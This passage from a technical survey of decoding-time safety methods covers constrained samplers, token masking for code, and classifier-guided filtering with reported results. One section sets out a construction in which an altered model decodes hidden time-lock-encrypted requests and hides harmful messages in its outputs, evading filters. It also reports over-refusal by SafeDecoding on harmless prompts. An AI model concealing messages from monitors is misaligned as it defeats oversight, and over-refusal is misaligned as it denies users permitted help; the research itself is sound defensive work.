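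All these results concern the worst case, and V is often easy to estimate roughly. An operator could generate 2,500 continuations of a prefix and count the safe ones, which would usually give V to within 0.02. But with 20 candidate tokens at each of 500 steps, this would take 25 million continuations for one answer. The estimate is also least useful on the most dangerous prompts. If V is 0.001 after one token and 0.002 after another, the counts would average 2.5 and 5, and chance could easily reverse their order. Many developers instead train a guide to estimate V in advance.

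### Samplers that waste fewer drafts

Constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS), the method of Parys and colleagues, produces the exact conditional distribution with fewer drafts than plain resampling. While the model writes a draft, the sampler checks at each position which next tokens would make a permitted ending impossible. It stores these dead ends in a tree and never enters them again. For each prefix, it records the probability of avoiding all the dead ends found so far and uses it in place of V in the ideal decoder's formula. This probability starts at 1 and falls towards V as the sampler finds more dead ends. A final check rejects any draft that still breaks the rule.

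In the A and B example, suppose the sampler has found dead ends that account for 80% of the continuations of A, and none after B. Its substitute for V is 0.2 after A, 1 after B and 0.6 at the start, so it samples A with probability 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.17. Half of the drafts that start with A now pass the final check, as do 90% of those that start with B. The acceptance rate rises from 50% to 83%, and exactly 10% of the accepted drafts start with A, as in the exact distribution.

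CARS saves the most work when a fast test can tell early that a draft cannot become valid, as it can for the grammar of a programming language. Without such a test the method is still exact, but it can rule out only complete drafts that have already failed. A model rarely writes the same long draft twice, so CARS would save very little with a classifier that judges only whole texts. It also works poorly when the model rarely writes anything valid. On one task, writing test files for a database, no exact method got 100 valid files from the Qwen models within 2,000 drafts.

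Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, can handle any rule that a program can check on the finished text. They train a second model to imitate the exact conditional distribution, then sample from it until an output passes the check. Every returned output passes, but their probabilities only approximate the exact distribution. Kim and colleagues prove that the second model's KL divergence from the exact distribution equals the distortion that remains in the returned outputs plus the negative logarithm of the acceptance rate. Training that makes this divergence small therefore limits both the distortion and the number of rejected samples.

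One test of GUARD used a semantic rule. A small model continued stories with sad openings, and a story was accepted only if a classifier scored its last sentence above 0.98 for joy. GUARD raised the acceptance rate from 0.5% to 30.6%. Prompting the model for a happy ending also raised the rate, but the stories turned cheerful abruptly and resembled one another more.

The following table gives the average number of drafts per accepted output in both sets of experiments.

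| Rule | Plain resampling | Faster sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Text contains "amazing" | 435 | 2.4 (GUARD) |
| Story has a happy ending | 200 | 3.3 (GUARD) |
| Text encodes a molecule of a given class | 7.9 | 1.8 (CARS) |
| XML file contains the required parts | more than 20 | 4.4 (CARS) |
| Database query is grammatical | 2.1 | 1.1 (CARS) |

GUARD's figures leave out training, which took 800,000 drafts for the "amazing" rule. GUARD then saves about 433 drafts per output, so it takes roughly 1,850 outputs to save as many drafts as training used, not counting the computation for updating the model. Each new rule needs its own training.

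### Samplers that approximate

*Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) describes Gen-C, a method that starts from a complete draft and repairs it. Gen-C uses the draft to build a simplified model in which each token's probability depends only on the other tokens of the draft. This model is simple enough for a program to impose a logical rule on it exactly. Gen-C then draws several candidates that obey the rule, weights each one to correct for the difference between the simplified model and the real one, and picks one at random according to the weights. The output always obeys the rule, but its distribution is exact only in the limit of infinitely many candidates.

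Gen-C works on whole sentences, so it can avoid the problem in the "malaria" example. A decoder that blocks an obscenity after "He's full of" has already written half the insult, but Gen-C can go back and produce "He's full-time employed".

The researchers tested the method on Llama 3 8B with a list of banned words. They sampled several continuations of each prompt and used Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier, to judge them. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation was 14.3% for the base model, 12.5% when the decoder blocked the listed words one token at a time, and 11.0% with Gen-C. Gen-C enforces the list perfectly, so the remaining toxicity did not depend on any listed word.

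Gen-C needs a rule in logical form, which semantic rules usually lack. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier instead. In its method, SConE, a separate model drafts a rough continuation for each of the most likely next tokens, and the classifier scores it. SConE then uses the classifier's gradient, which describes how the score would change if the words changed slightly, to estimate the average score of similar continuations. It uses this average as its estimate of V in the ideal decoder's formula.

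The researchers tested SConE on 400 prompts with a small Llama model, generating ten continuations of up to 25 tokens for each prompt. Without steering, 149 prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Best-of-N sampling, which generates several drafts and keeps the one with the best score, reduced this to 11 prompts, and SConE reduced it to one. When the researchers used SConE to steer toward toxicity instead, it produced toxic text for 375 of the 400 prompts, so an operator could also use the method to make a model more harmful.

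These results are impressive, but the evaluation scored the text with the same classifier that SConE used to steer it. They show that SConE is good at producing text that the classifier scores well, but people might judge some of that text differently. SConE also has no proven bound on the error in its estimates, so unlike GUARD and Gen-C, it can't guarantee that an output passes even its own check.

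### Filters that run faster than the model

Operators usually want a filter or guide that uses much less compute than the model itself. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show that for some models, no such filter can recognise harmful prompts.

Their proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which takes a long time to solve even with many computers working in parallel. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so n is 77, and that r is 2 and t is 10. A solver has to square ten times to reach the answer, 16. Ten squarings raise r to the power 2^10 = 1,024, but the puzzle's maker can replace this exponent with its remainder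 after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can work them out from n.

An attacker makes such a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits. The attacker then runs a program that writes innocent prompts, and supplies these bits wherever the program would make a random choice. The resulting prompt reads like any other. The model has been altered to recover the bits from the prompt, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and answer it. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't run long enough to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell this prompt from an innocent one.

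The theorem assumes that repeated squaring has no shortcut for someone who doesn't know the primes, and that innocent prompts vary enough to hide the bits. It also needs a large gap in speed, with the filter's running time below a fixed fractional power of t. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the model has a public key, the result extends to every filter that runs in polynomial time, including filters slower than the model.

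Ball and colleagues prove that such models exist but concede that the models may be contrived. They point out that weaknesses which first looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The theorem gives little reason to think that an ordinary chatbot contains a hidden puzzle solver. It is more worrying for an operator who runs a model from a developer they don't trust.

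A second theorem covers output filters. The altered model hides an encrypted harmful message in the random choices behind its answer, which looks like one from a harmless model. Even a filter that runs for much longer than the model can't tell the two apart. An answer counts as harmful if an idealized judge, which can solve even extremely long puzzles, finds a harmful message in it. The judge represents real-world consequences that nobody can easily foresee. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that saves money by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. Output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, as they note, so the theorem has little bearing on a sexualized description that any reader would notice.

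Both theorems apply only partly to a guide that reads text during decoding. Before the first token, the guide has only the prompt, and the first theorem applies if the guide is fast enough. But once decoding starts, the altered model answers the hidden request much as the original model would answer an open request, so the harmful text appears in plain words and the guide can react to it.

The second theorem limits what a text-only guide can detect, because anyone could run the guide over a finished answer, one prefix at a time, and so use it as the kind of output filter the theorem covers. However, a decoder may be able to destroy the hidden message without detecting it. In the proof, the malicious model makes the random choices that carry the message. If the operator's decoder makes those choices with its own random numbers, the model can get a chosen message through only by giving almost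 all the probability to the tokens it needs, and the decoder has access to those probabilities.

The theorems do not cover a guide that reads the model's internal states, because their filters have no access to those states. In the first construction, the model has to solve the puzzle itself, so the decrypted request exists somewhere in its computation and the guide would not need to repeat the work. Finding the request there could still be very difficult. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters with only black-box access to the model, which can query it but can't inspect how it works.

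## Constraints enforced exactly: code, plans and structured output

Researchers have built decoders that enforce certain semantic properties by construction, mostly for code. Such a decoder can stop a model from writing a program that confuses text with numbers, names a database column that does not exist, or might divide by zero. In each case, the output is in a formal language, and software can check it against the rule before it is finished.

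### Token masking

These decoders use token masking. At each step, they set a token's probability to zero if a checker finds that no valid completion could follow it.

Suppose a model is writing a C function that takes an integer called num, and the rule forbids any code that could divide by zero. The model has written "return 16 /", and its probabilities for the next token are 0.7 for "num", 0.2 for "(" and 0.1 for "2". The checker rejects "num" (assuming no other variable name begins with those letters), because num could be zero and nothing the model writes afterwards can put a test before this division. It keeps "2", and it keeps "(" because the model could continue with "(num == 0 ? 1 : num)", which equals 1 if num is zero and num otherwise. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.67 for "(" and 0.33 for "2".

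If the function had begun with "if (num == 0) return 0;", the checker would have accepted "num", because the program would reach the division only when num is not zero. Whether a token is safe therefore depends on what the program does.

*ChopChop* proves that masking is sound even with a faulty checker, as long as the decoder correctly tests each finished text before returning it. A checker that accepts too many tokens leads the model into dead ends, and one that accepts too few prevents it from writing some permitted programs. Even with a perfect checker, masking distorts the probabilities of the permitted outputs, as the "malaria" example showed.

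### Types and equivalent programs

*ChopChop* presents a tool that takes a grammar and a rule from the user. The tool builds a compact description of every program that could start with the current prefix, usually an infinite set. It then removes programs that break the rule and rejects the prefix if none are left. In the paper's example, the model must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and has written "1+2" so far. The tool rejects "+" as the next token, because the sum would then contain the even number 2. It accepts another "2", because the model could still write "1+221".

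Whether a valid program is still reachable is undecidable in general, even for some rules that are easy to check on a finished program. The tool therefore uses approximations. One application is type safety in TypeScript, a common language for web software. A type-safe program never uses one kind of data where it needs another, such as text in place of a number. The checker keeps every type-safe program, but it also lets through some partial programs that cannot be completed into type-safe ones.

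The other application is rewriting a program as an equivalent one. Rice's theorem rules out an exact test of equivalence for programs in general, so the tool accepts only programs that can be produced from the original using a fixed list of algebraic rules, such as replacing x + y with y + x. This could block equivalent programs that the rules can't produce, but the researchers found only eight possible cases among 600 programs written without the semantic constraint.

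The experiments covered three code-writing models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, each run at five temperatures, on ten rewriting tasks and 72 TypeScript tasks. The table gives the share of runs that produced a valid program.

| Task | No constraint | Grammar only | Semantic constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a program as an equivalent one | 17% | 26% | 83% |
| Write TypeScript that compiles | 72% | 60% | 86% |

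Under the semantic constraint, a run fails when the model does not finish a program within the time and length limits, so the user gets no program rather than an invalid one. A program that compiles can still do the wrong thing.

The grammar alone was a weak constraint on the rewriting tasks. One model wrote "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program", which the grammar accepted as a series of function calls. The semantic constraint rules this out because no such functions exist. On the TypeScript tasks, the grammar made results worse because it covers only part of the language and blocks valid programs that use the rest. This happened even though the researchers had limited the test to the 72 of 809 tasks that can be solved with that part. An earlier tool built for TypeScript types, which covers more of the language, succeeded in 96% of runs.

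Some dead ends result from choices the model made many lines earlier. In one program generated with only the grammar enforced, the model declared a variable constant and tried to change it several lines later. The semantic constraint would block the change but not the declaration, which was harmless when the model wrote it. When blocked in this way, models tend to fill the remaining space with comments or blank lines, or to nest arithmetic more and more deeply until time runs out.

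The checks are slow but usable. The largest model took 81 milliseconds to produce a token without constraints, and checking TypeScript added 107 to 173 milliseconds.

### Division by zero and null pointers in C

In *AGDECODE*, Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026) enforce the rule from the division example and two others. One forbids using a null pointer (a memory address that points to nothing), and the other forbids reading a variable before it has a value. Their system, AGDecode, attaches logical conditions to the grammar of C, such as requiring a divisor to be nonzero. It translates the unfinished program into logical formulas, with placeholders for the missing parts, and passes them to Z3, a program that solves logical problems.

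One test program began with "assert(arr)", a line that stops the program if arr is a null pointer. Further down, the model wrote "arr[" to read from that address, and the checker allowed it. When the researchers deleted the first line, the checker rejected the bracket.

Maghera and colleagues prove that the method is sound and permissive if the solver always finds the answer. They gave it five seconds per query, but on 77 programming tasks with a 13-billion-parameter model, 22% to 25% of queries timed out. Rejecting a token took a median of one or two milliseconds, but confirming that a token was safe took between 1.1 and 2 seconds.

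When the solver times out, an operator can either reject the token, which keeps the method sound but blocks some permitted code, or accept it and hope that a later query verifies the whole prefix. The researchers chose to accept it, but their prototype could not go back and replace tokens when a later query failed. They report how long the solver took but not how many tasks ended in a verified program, so the experiment provides more evidence about speed than about safety.

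Many timeouts came from half-written expressions. After "list[i", the solver has to consider every expression that begins with "i", but the finished statement is usually easy to check. Maghera and colleagues therefore suggest checking at the end of each statement and going back if the check fails. They also left out a full model of the computer's memory, so the system cannot guarantee memory safety in general, and a program that passes could still read past the end of an array.

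### Plans that are valid but useless

Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo (2025), in *SEM-CTRL*, apply masking to plans, puzzles and structured data. They write their rules as an answer set grammar, which adds logical conditions and background facts to an ordinary grammar. One of their tests is Blocksworld, a planning problem in which a robot hand must rearrange blocks into a given pattern. One rule is that the hand must be empty before it picks up a block. At each step, a solver works out which actions are possible in the current state, and the decoder masks the rest.

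A plan that picks up a block and puts it down again satisfies every rule but may get no closer to the goal. To find plans that reach the goal, SEM-CTRL adds Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many valid continuations, scores the resulting plans by their distance from the goal, and explores the promising branches further. The researchers tested each component on 50 problems, using Llama models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

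| Model and method | Plan obeys the rules | Plan reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, no constraint | 0% | 0% |
| 1B, masking | 100% | 6% |
| 1B, masking and search | 100% | 76% |
| 70B, no constraint | 40% | 30% |
| 70B, masking | 100% | 40% |
| 70B, masking and search | 100% | 98% |

Masking made every plan from the small model executable, but 94% of them still failed. The search fixed most of these failures because Blocksworld has a formal goal, and conventional planning software can estimate how far a plan is from reaching it. On the full set of 600 problems, the complete method solved 74% with the small model and 96.8% with the large one. With the large model, checking the rules averaged 36 seconds per problem.

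### Robots, where the tokens are actions

Some robots run on models whose tokens stand for movements. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) constrains such models with signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on how measured quantities change over time. One rule keeps a robot out of certain areas at all times. Another bars it from one area until it has visited a second, and a third bars it from returning to an area once it has left.

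The robot's position does not appear in the tokens, so the decoder has to predict it. For each possible action, a simple model of the robot's motion estimates the next position, and the decoder masks the action if the predicted path breaks the rule. Kapoor and colleagues say the guarantee holds "under assumed dynamics". If the motion model predicts that the robot will stop five centimetres outside a forbidden area, but its wheels slip by ten, the robot enters the area even though the decoder worked as designed.

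They also offer a softer method, which favours actions whose predicted paths satisfy the rule by a wide margin. Every action keeps some probability, so the robot can still choose one that the motion model has wrongly judged unsafe, but it can also choose one that really is unsafe. The method therefore gives up the guarantee. They accept this because strict masking can prevent the robot from completing its task.

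### What a grammar can secure

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, describe a general limit on what masking can enforce. They study "decode-time grammars", which the decoder updates as the text grows. The decoder keeps a list of existing names, such as the variables declared so far or the columns of a database. Wherever the grammar requires a name, the model can choose only from this list.

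In a test with 60 database queries, a small model with the permitted columns in its prompt got the right result 93% of the time but made four references to columns that did not exist. When the model could retry after errors, it got 90% right and made five such references. With masking, every query was right and none named a missing column. Across all the settings timed, the full system produced tokens about 17% more slowly than unconstrained decoding.

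Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of grammar can guarantee that every name exists and has the right type, that its declaration comes before its use, and that the dimensions of data tables match where they need to. In general, it cannot guarantee that a value is correct, that a program will stop, or that a condition on changing data continues to hold. The decoder would need an additional checker for these.

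The model can also choose the wrong name from the list. When it writes commands for Git, which manages versions of code, masking ensures that it switches to a version that exists, but not necessarily the one the user wanted. The guarantee holds only if the list is accurate.

### Why truth and sexualization are different

These methods all need a formal specification, a restricted language and a checker that works on partial outputs. A general rule that answers be true, or that a text not sexualize anyone, has none of the three.

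Suppose a model has written "The capital of Australia is", and the decoder permits only names from a list of cities. The model can't invent a city, but it can write "Sydney", which is on the list and wrong. The operator could look up the capital in a database and permit only "Canberra". The sentence would then be as reliable as the database, but the guarantee would cover only that blank. In open text, the model could write that somebody flew to Sydney to watch the federal parliament vote, which implies the same falsehood without any blank to constrain. To catch it, a checker would need a formal account of everything a sentence implies and a record of the facts to compare it with.

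Masking would also block few tokens, even if the checker had access to every fact. The model can still correct nearly any false prefix, as in the Great Wall example, so the checker would allow almost every token until the model was about to end the text.

A ban on sexualization suits masking better in this respect, because an apology does not undo a sexual description of a real classmate. But the ban is hard to specify. The condition for division is that the divisor is not zero, and nobody has a comparable condition for sexualization, which depends on context and on the reader.

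An operator could make the condition unnecessary by restricting what the model can output. For example, a clothes shop could limit its assistant to filling in sizes, colours and prices in sentences that staff had approved. The assistant could not sexualize a customer unless an approved sentence already did, but it would also be unable to answer questions the staff had not foreseen.

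## Sampling guided by a learned safety classifier

When nobody can write down the condition that makes a text safe, a developer can train a classifier on examples to guide the decoder. The classifier estimates V, the chance of a safe ending from the current prefix, and the decoder favours tokens with higher estimates. If the estimates were perfect, a threshold on V would make every output safe. Real classifiers make errors, and the formula the decoder uses to turn estimates into token choices determines how much harm those errors do.

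### Training a guide on unfinished text

To train a guide, the developer has the base model write many responses, labels each finished response as safe (1) or unsafe (0), and gives that label to every prefix of the response. Suppose 100 training responses begin "First, you will need", and 70 of them are labeled safe. For this prefix, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.7, which is an estimate of V. Most long prefixes occur only once in the data, so the guide has to generalize from similar ones.

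*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) used this recipe to make GPT-2, an early language model, complete rhyming couplets. Given the first line of the couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, the base model never produced a second line with the right metre, rhyme and sentence ending. With a guide for each of the three requirements, it succeeded 44% of the time. In one couplet, it had to rhyme with "fear" on the tenth syllable. After seven syllables it could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty clear", which put the rhyme in the right place. A classifier that scored only the words so far would not have favoured "pretty".

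The labels substitute for the true V, which nobody can observe. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) showed in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* that this substitution works, under some technical conditions, if the base model generated the training responses. If the responses came from people or another model, the guide would learn how those writers tend to finish a text.

Mudgal and colleagues also trained guides in a second way, using the fact that V for a prefix is the average of V one token later:

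V(prefix) = sum over all tokens of P(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token)

In the earlier example with two equally likely first tokens, V is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B, which averages to the 0.5 at the start. Training adjusts the guide until its estimate for each prefix matches the average of its estimates for the next step, while finished responses keep their labels. This passes information about the ending back to earlier prefixes. The training responses can come from any writer.

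### Early formulas, 2021 to 2024

A decoder with an estimate of V for each candidate token needs a rule for combining it with the base model's probability. Yang and Klein multiply the two and rescale the results to sum to one:

P(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token)

This is the ideal decoder's formula with an estimate in place of the true V. Yang and Klein state that it cannot fully guarantee the desired property because the guide is approximate and their decoder considers only the 200 most probable tokens at each step.

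Mudgal and colleagues use an exponential tilt instead:

P(token | prefix) × exp(λ × V(prefix + token))

The number λ sets the strength of the steering, and at zero the base model is unchanged. The formula gives the exact next-token probabilities that maximize λ times the expected gain in V, minus the KL divergence between those probabilities and the base model's. A common form of reinforcement learning makes the same trade-off during training. With log V in place of V and λ equal to 1, the formula becomes Yang and Klein's product.

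The tilt never removes a token. With λ = 2, a token that is certain to lead to a safe output gains a factor of e², about 7.4, over one that is certain to lead to a harmful output. If the base model assigns the harmful token 100 times the probability of the safe one, the decoder will still usually sample the harmful token.

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, add the two quantities:

score = LM(token | prefix) + w × r(prefix + token)

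Here LM is the base model's score for the token, w is a weight, and r comes from a reward model trained on pairs of responses to give the one people preferred a higher score. The decoder scores the k most probable tokens and either picks the one with the highest score or samples among them. If LM is the logarithm of the probability and the decoder samples at temperature 1, the sampling distribution is again the exponential tilt, with r in place of V.

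ARGS raised the average reward by 19.6% compared with greedy decoding, although the same reward model was used for both steering and scoring. The average reward fell when the weight w was too large. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight favours tokens that score well immediately but lead to a worse response. ARGS remains a standard baseline, for instance in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026).

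#### Expert and anti-expert models

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steered without a classifier. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on toxic comments, as an "anti-expert", and another on harmless comments, as an "expert". The decoder then weights each token by

P(token | prefix) × (P_expert(token | prefix) / P_anti-expert(token | prefix))^α

where α sets the strength. After "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", the anti-expert gives "her" a higher probability than "his", so the decoder makes "her" less likely. By Bayes' rule, the ratio measures how much a token changes the odds that the text is harmless, so the two models together do much the same work as a guide.

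Liu and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and scored them with Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52.0% with plain GPT-2 to 12.8% with DExperts, with some loss of fluency. They warn that such classifiers are far from accurate, so they also showed pairs of single continuations to human raters. The raters judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 more often than the reverse, but only by a margin of 10%. A single continuation is much less likely to be toxic than the worst of 25, which leaves less room for improvement.

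*SafeDecoding* (2024) similarly compares the base model with a safety expert to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. It reduced the success rate of four kinds of jailbreak on the Vicuna model from 88–100% to 0–4%.

*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) later found that SafeDecoding refuses far too many harmless prompts. On ToxicChat, a set of about 5,000 mostly harmless prompts, it refused 62.9% of the harmless ones, compared with 15.5% for greedy decoding. On XSTest, whose harmless questions include "How do I whittle a knife?", SafeDecoding refused 45.1% of the harmless questions. Greedy decoding refused 57.6%, so the tested models were already too cautious about alarming words.

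#### Fewer calls to the guide

Scoring every candidate token takes a lot of compute. For a 128-token response with 40 candidates per token, ARGS calls the reward model 5,120 times. Mudgal and colleagues reduced the work by having the base model write several short blocks of text and keeping the one with the best score.

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CARDS, which chooses the length of each block as the model writes. Reward models are trained on whole responses and can misjudge a text that stops in the middle of a thought. CARDS therefore ends a block when the base model is uncertain about the next token, which often happens where a new unit of meaning begins. It then gives the text so far a reward score r and accepts the new block with probability exp((r − τ)/β), or with certainty if r exceeds τ. The target τ rises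 as the text grows, and a larger β makes low-scoring blocks more likely to be accepted. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, CARDS needed about 39 reward-model calls per response and took 76 minutes to generate 100 responses, compared with 239 minutes for ARGS.

With Mistral 7B, CARDS raised the average reward on ordinary test conversations from 5.05 to 12.49, but on a benchmark of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell only from 71% to 63%. The reward model had learned a general preference for helpful and harmless responses, so a response could score much higher without being much safer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of reward models is a critical bottleneck for such methods.

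### Filtering by a threshold

The methods above adjust token probabilities even when every likely continuation is safe. Suppose two harmless tokens have V of 0.90 and 0.99. A tilt with λ = 10 makes the second token about 2.5 times as likely relative to the first, for almost no gain in safety. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, proposed a method that leaves such tokens alone. It removes every token whose V is below a threshold c and rescales the rest:

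P(token | prefix) if V(prefix + token) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

The remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities. The researchers prove that, of all next-token distributions that exclude tokens below the threshold, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

The following table applies each formula to the first token of the A and B example and leaves the second token to the base model. The expert was trained on the safe outputs and the anti-expert on the unsafe ones. The ARGS row uses V as the reward and takes the token with the best score.

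| Rule for the first token | Probability of A | Share of safe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product, P × V | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Tilt, λ = 2 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Expert and anti-expert, α = 1 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| ARGS, any positive w | 0 | 0.90 |
| Threshold, c = 0.2 | 0 | 0.90 |

The threshold of 0.2 excludes A, whose value is 0.1. This raises the share of safe outputs from 0.5 to 0.9, but the decoder can no longer produce the safe outputs that start with A, which make up 10% of all safe outputs.

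### A limit on false interventions

Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Let p be the value of V for the prompt alone. Among the outputs that would have been safe without the filter, the share it disturbs is at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

For a set of prompts, the second factor is an average over the prompts that led to safe outputs. In the example, c is 0.2 and p is 0.5, so the limit is 0.25 × 1 = 25%, while the actual loss is 10%.

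The proof uses the odds that an output will be unsafe, (1 − V)/V. In the example, these odds start at 1, then become 9 after A or 1/9 after B. Of the outputs that end up safe, 10% start with A and 90% with B, so their average odds after the first token are 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1, the same as at the start. In general, the average over safe outputs never rises above its starting value, (1 − p)/p. V is below 0.2 when the odds are above 4. If the average is at most 1, at most a quarter of the safe outputs can have odds above 4 at any one step. Ville's inequality extends this bound to safe outputs whose odds exceed 4 at any point in the text.

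The bound is tightest on ordinary prompts. At the same threshold, if 90% of a prompt's outputs are safe, the filter disturbs less than 3% of them. If only 10% are safe, the formula gives 225%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%.

The proof requires the true V, so it does not cover a filter that uses estimates. For such filters, Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold from data. They have the base model answer a separate set of prompts, keep the safe answers, and record the lowest estimate of V in each. Suppose there are 100 safe answers and the operator will accept interventions on at most 25% of safe outputs, a level the researchers call α (unrelated to the α in the expert formula). The method picks the highest threshold that would have triggered interventions on no more than 24 of the 100. The 25% limit then holds on average for new prompts of the same kind, however poor the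 guide is. A poor guide leads to a lower threshold, which stops fewer unsafe outputs, and the method does not guarantee any limit on the rate of unsafe outputs.

### What a perfect guide would achieve

Einbinder and colleagues also prove that filtering with the true V never lowers the probability of a safe output and keeps that probability at or above c. The definitions imply a stronger result. Every output is safe and the decoder never gets stuck if the guide is perfect, the decoder applies a threshold above zero to every token, V for the prompt is at least as high as that threshold, and the text has a length limit.

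The decoder always has a token it can choose, because V for a prefix is the average of V over the possible next tokens. If that average is at least c, at least one token must have a value of at least c. Choosing such a token gives a new prefix whose value is also at least c, so the same reasoning applies to the next token.

The output is safe because a threshold above zero excludes every last token that would complete an unsafe output, for which V is 0.

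With a perfect guide, therefore, a threshold of 0.01 prevents unsafe outputs as reliably as one of 0.5, and the choice affects only which safe outputs remain possible. In the example, a threshold of 0.2 on both tokens makes every output safe but excludes those that start with A. A threshold of 0.05 allows them, but half of all outputs then start with A, compared with a tenth in the exact conditional distribution. Yang and Klein's product would give the exact conditional distribution if V were perfect. A tilt with λ = 2 on both tokens would still leave about 10% of outputs unsafe.

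If the filter fails in practice on a prompt that starts above the threshold, the cause must therefore be an error in the guide or a shortcut in the decoder. Among the guide's errors, only those on finished text let unsafe outputs through. If the guide always recognised an unsafe output at the last token, and the decoder never accepted a token below the threshold, every completed output would be safe even if all the earlier estimates were wrong. The earlier errors would only make the decoder reject safe outputs or reach a point where no token passes.

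### The filter in practice

Einbinder and colleagues' guide is a small network that reads the base model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes at each token. To train it, they sampled 16 or 24 responses from the base model for each of 5,000 prompts and used Llama 3.1 8B to label each response as safe or unsafe.

The guide ranked responses by risk well, but its probability estimates differed from the observed frequency of safe outputs by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. Given only the first quarter of each response, it recognised only 53% of the unsafe responses on BeaverTails, a set of prompts about harmful subjects, at a cutoff of 0.5.

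An error affects the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold. In the example, an error of 0.05 makes no difference at c = 0.2, because the estimate for A stays below the threshold. The same error could shift up to 5% of the probability under a tilt with λ = 2. But if the true value for A were 0.19, an error of 0.01 would be enough for the filter to restore A to its full probability of 0.5.

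Checking the whole vocabulary at each step would take too long, so the decoder draws one token from the base model and keeps it if its estimate passes the threshold. Otherwise, it draws up to 39 more and keeps the first that passes. If none of the 40 passes, it uses the one with the highest estimate.

Forty draws can miss every token that passes. This happens about 13% of the time if those tokens have a combined probability of 5%, and 67% of the time if they have a combined probability of 1%. After a fallback, the true V may be below the threshold, and then even a perfect guide does not guarantee that any later token will pass. On a dangerous prompt, V may be below the threshold from the start. An operator could replace the fallback with a refusal, which would be safer but would end more responses early.

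### Results

The researchers tested the filter on small open models such as Mistral 7B. The table gives results for HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. Of the base model's answers, 84% were harmless.

| Accepted rate of false interventions (α) | Harmless | Helpful | Same text as base model | Responses that used the fallback | Tokens per second |
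|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 0.5% | 69 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 1.5% | 65 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 4.5% | 62 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 9.5% | 57 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 68.0% | 45 |

The actual rate of false interventions stayed close to the level the researchers had chosen. At a rate of 5%, the filter did not measurably improve safety. At 45%, it removed more than half of the harmful answers and left 44% of all answers identical to the base model's. Rates above 65% brought no further gain in safety, and most responses then needed the fallback.

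The fall in helpfulness is hard to interpret because the judge counted an answer as helpful if it did what the user asked, even when the user asked for help with a crime. Some of the fall therefore came from the filter working as intended.

The filter's largest improvement was on PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of safety prompts, where it raised the share of harmless answers from 76% to 93.5%. Controlled decoding, which uses the exponential tilt, reached 79.5%. The settings favored the filter, which ran at α = 85%, a level the researchers do not recommend, and left only 11.6% of answers unchanged. Controlled decoding ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest of the five settings tested, which can change the relative probability of two tokens by a factor of at most 1.22. When the researchers varied the strength of every method, the filter had no advantage on this dataset in the trade-off between safety and helpfulness,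 though its answers stayed closer to the base model's.

All the harmlessness figures come from Llama 3.1 8B, which also labelled the guide's training data. The experiments therefore measure how well the filtered answers meet Llama's standard of harmlessness. The researchers compared their own labels with Llama's on 280 examples and agreed on 91.4%. Where Llama is wrong, the guide learns the same mistake, and the filter may then favour harmful answers that Llama labels harmless.

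The judge's instructions also treated any answer containing a slur as unsafe, even one that quoted the slur to explain why it is offensive. A filter that closely matches the judge's labels will suppress such explanations too.

When a user asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the base model began to give advice on planning a theft, and the filter turned the answer towards jewellery appraisal. But an intervention can also make a safe response harmful. When another user asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, the base model refused and suggested reading about the history of the term. With the filter at α = 25%, the response began with the same refusal but then started to describe how the device is made.

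## Guarantees stated for guided decoding and what they assume

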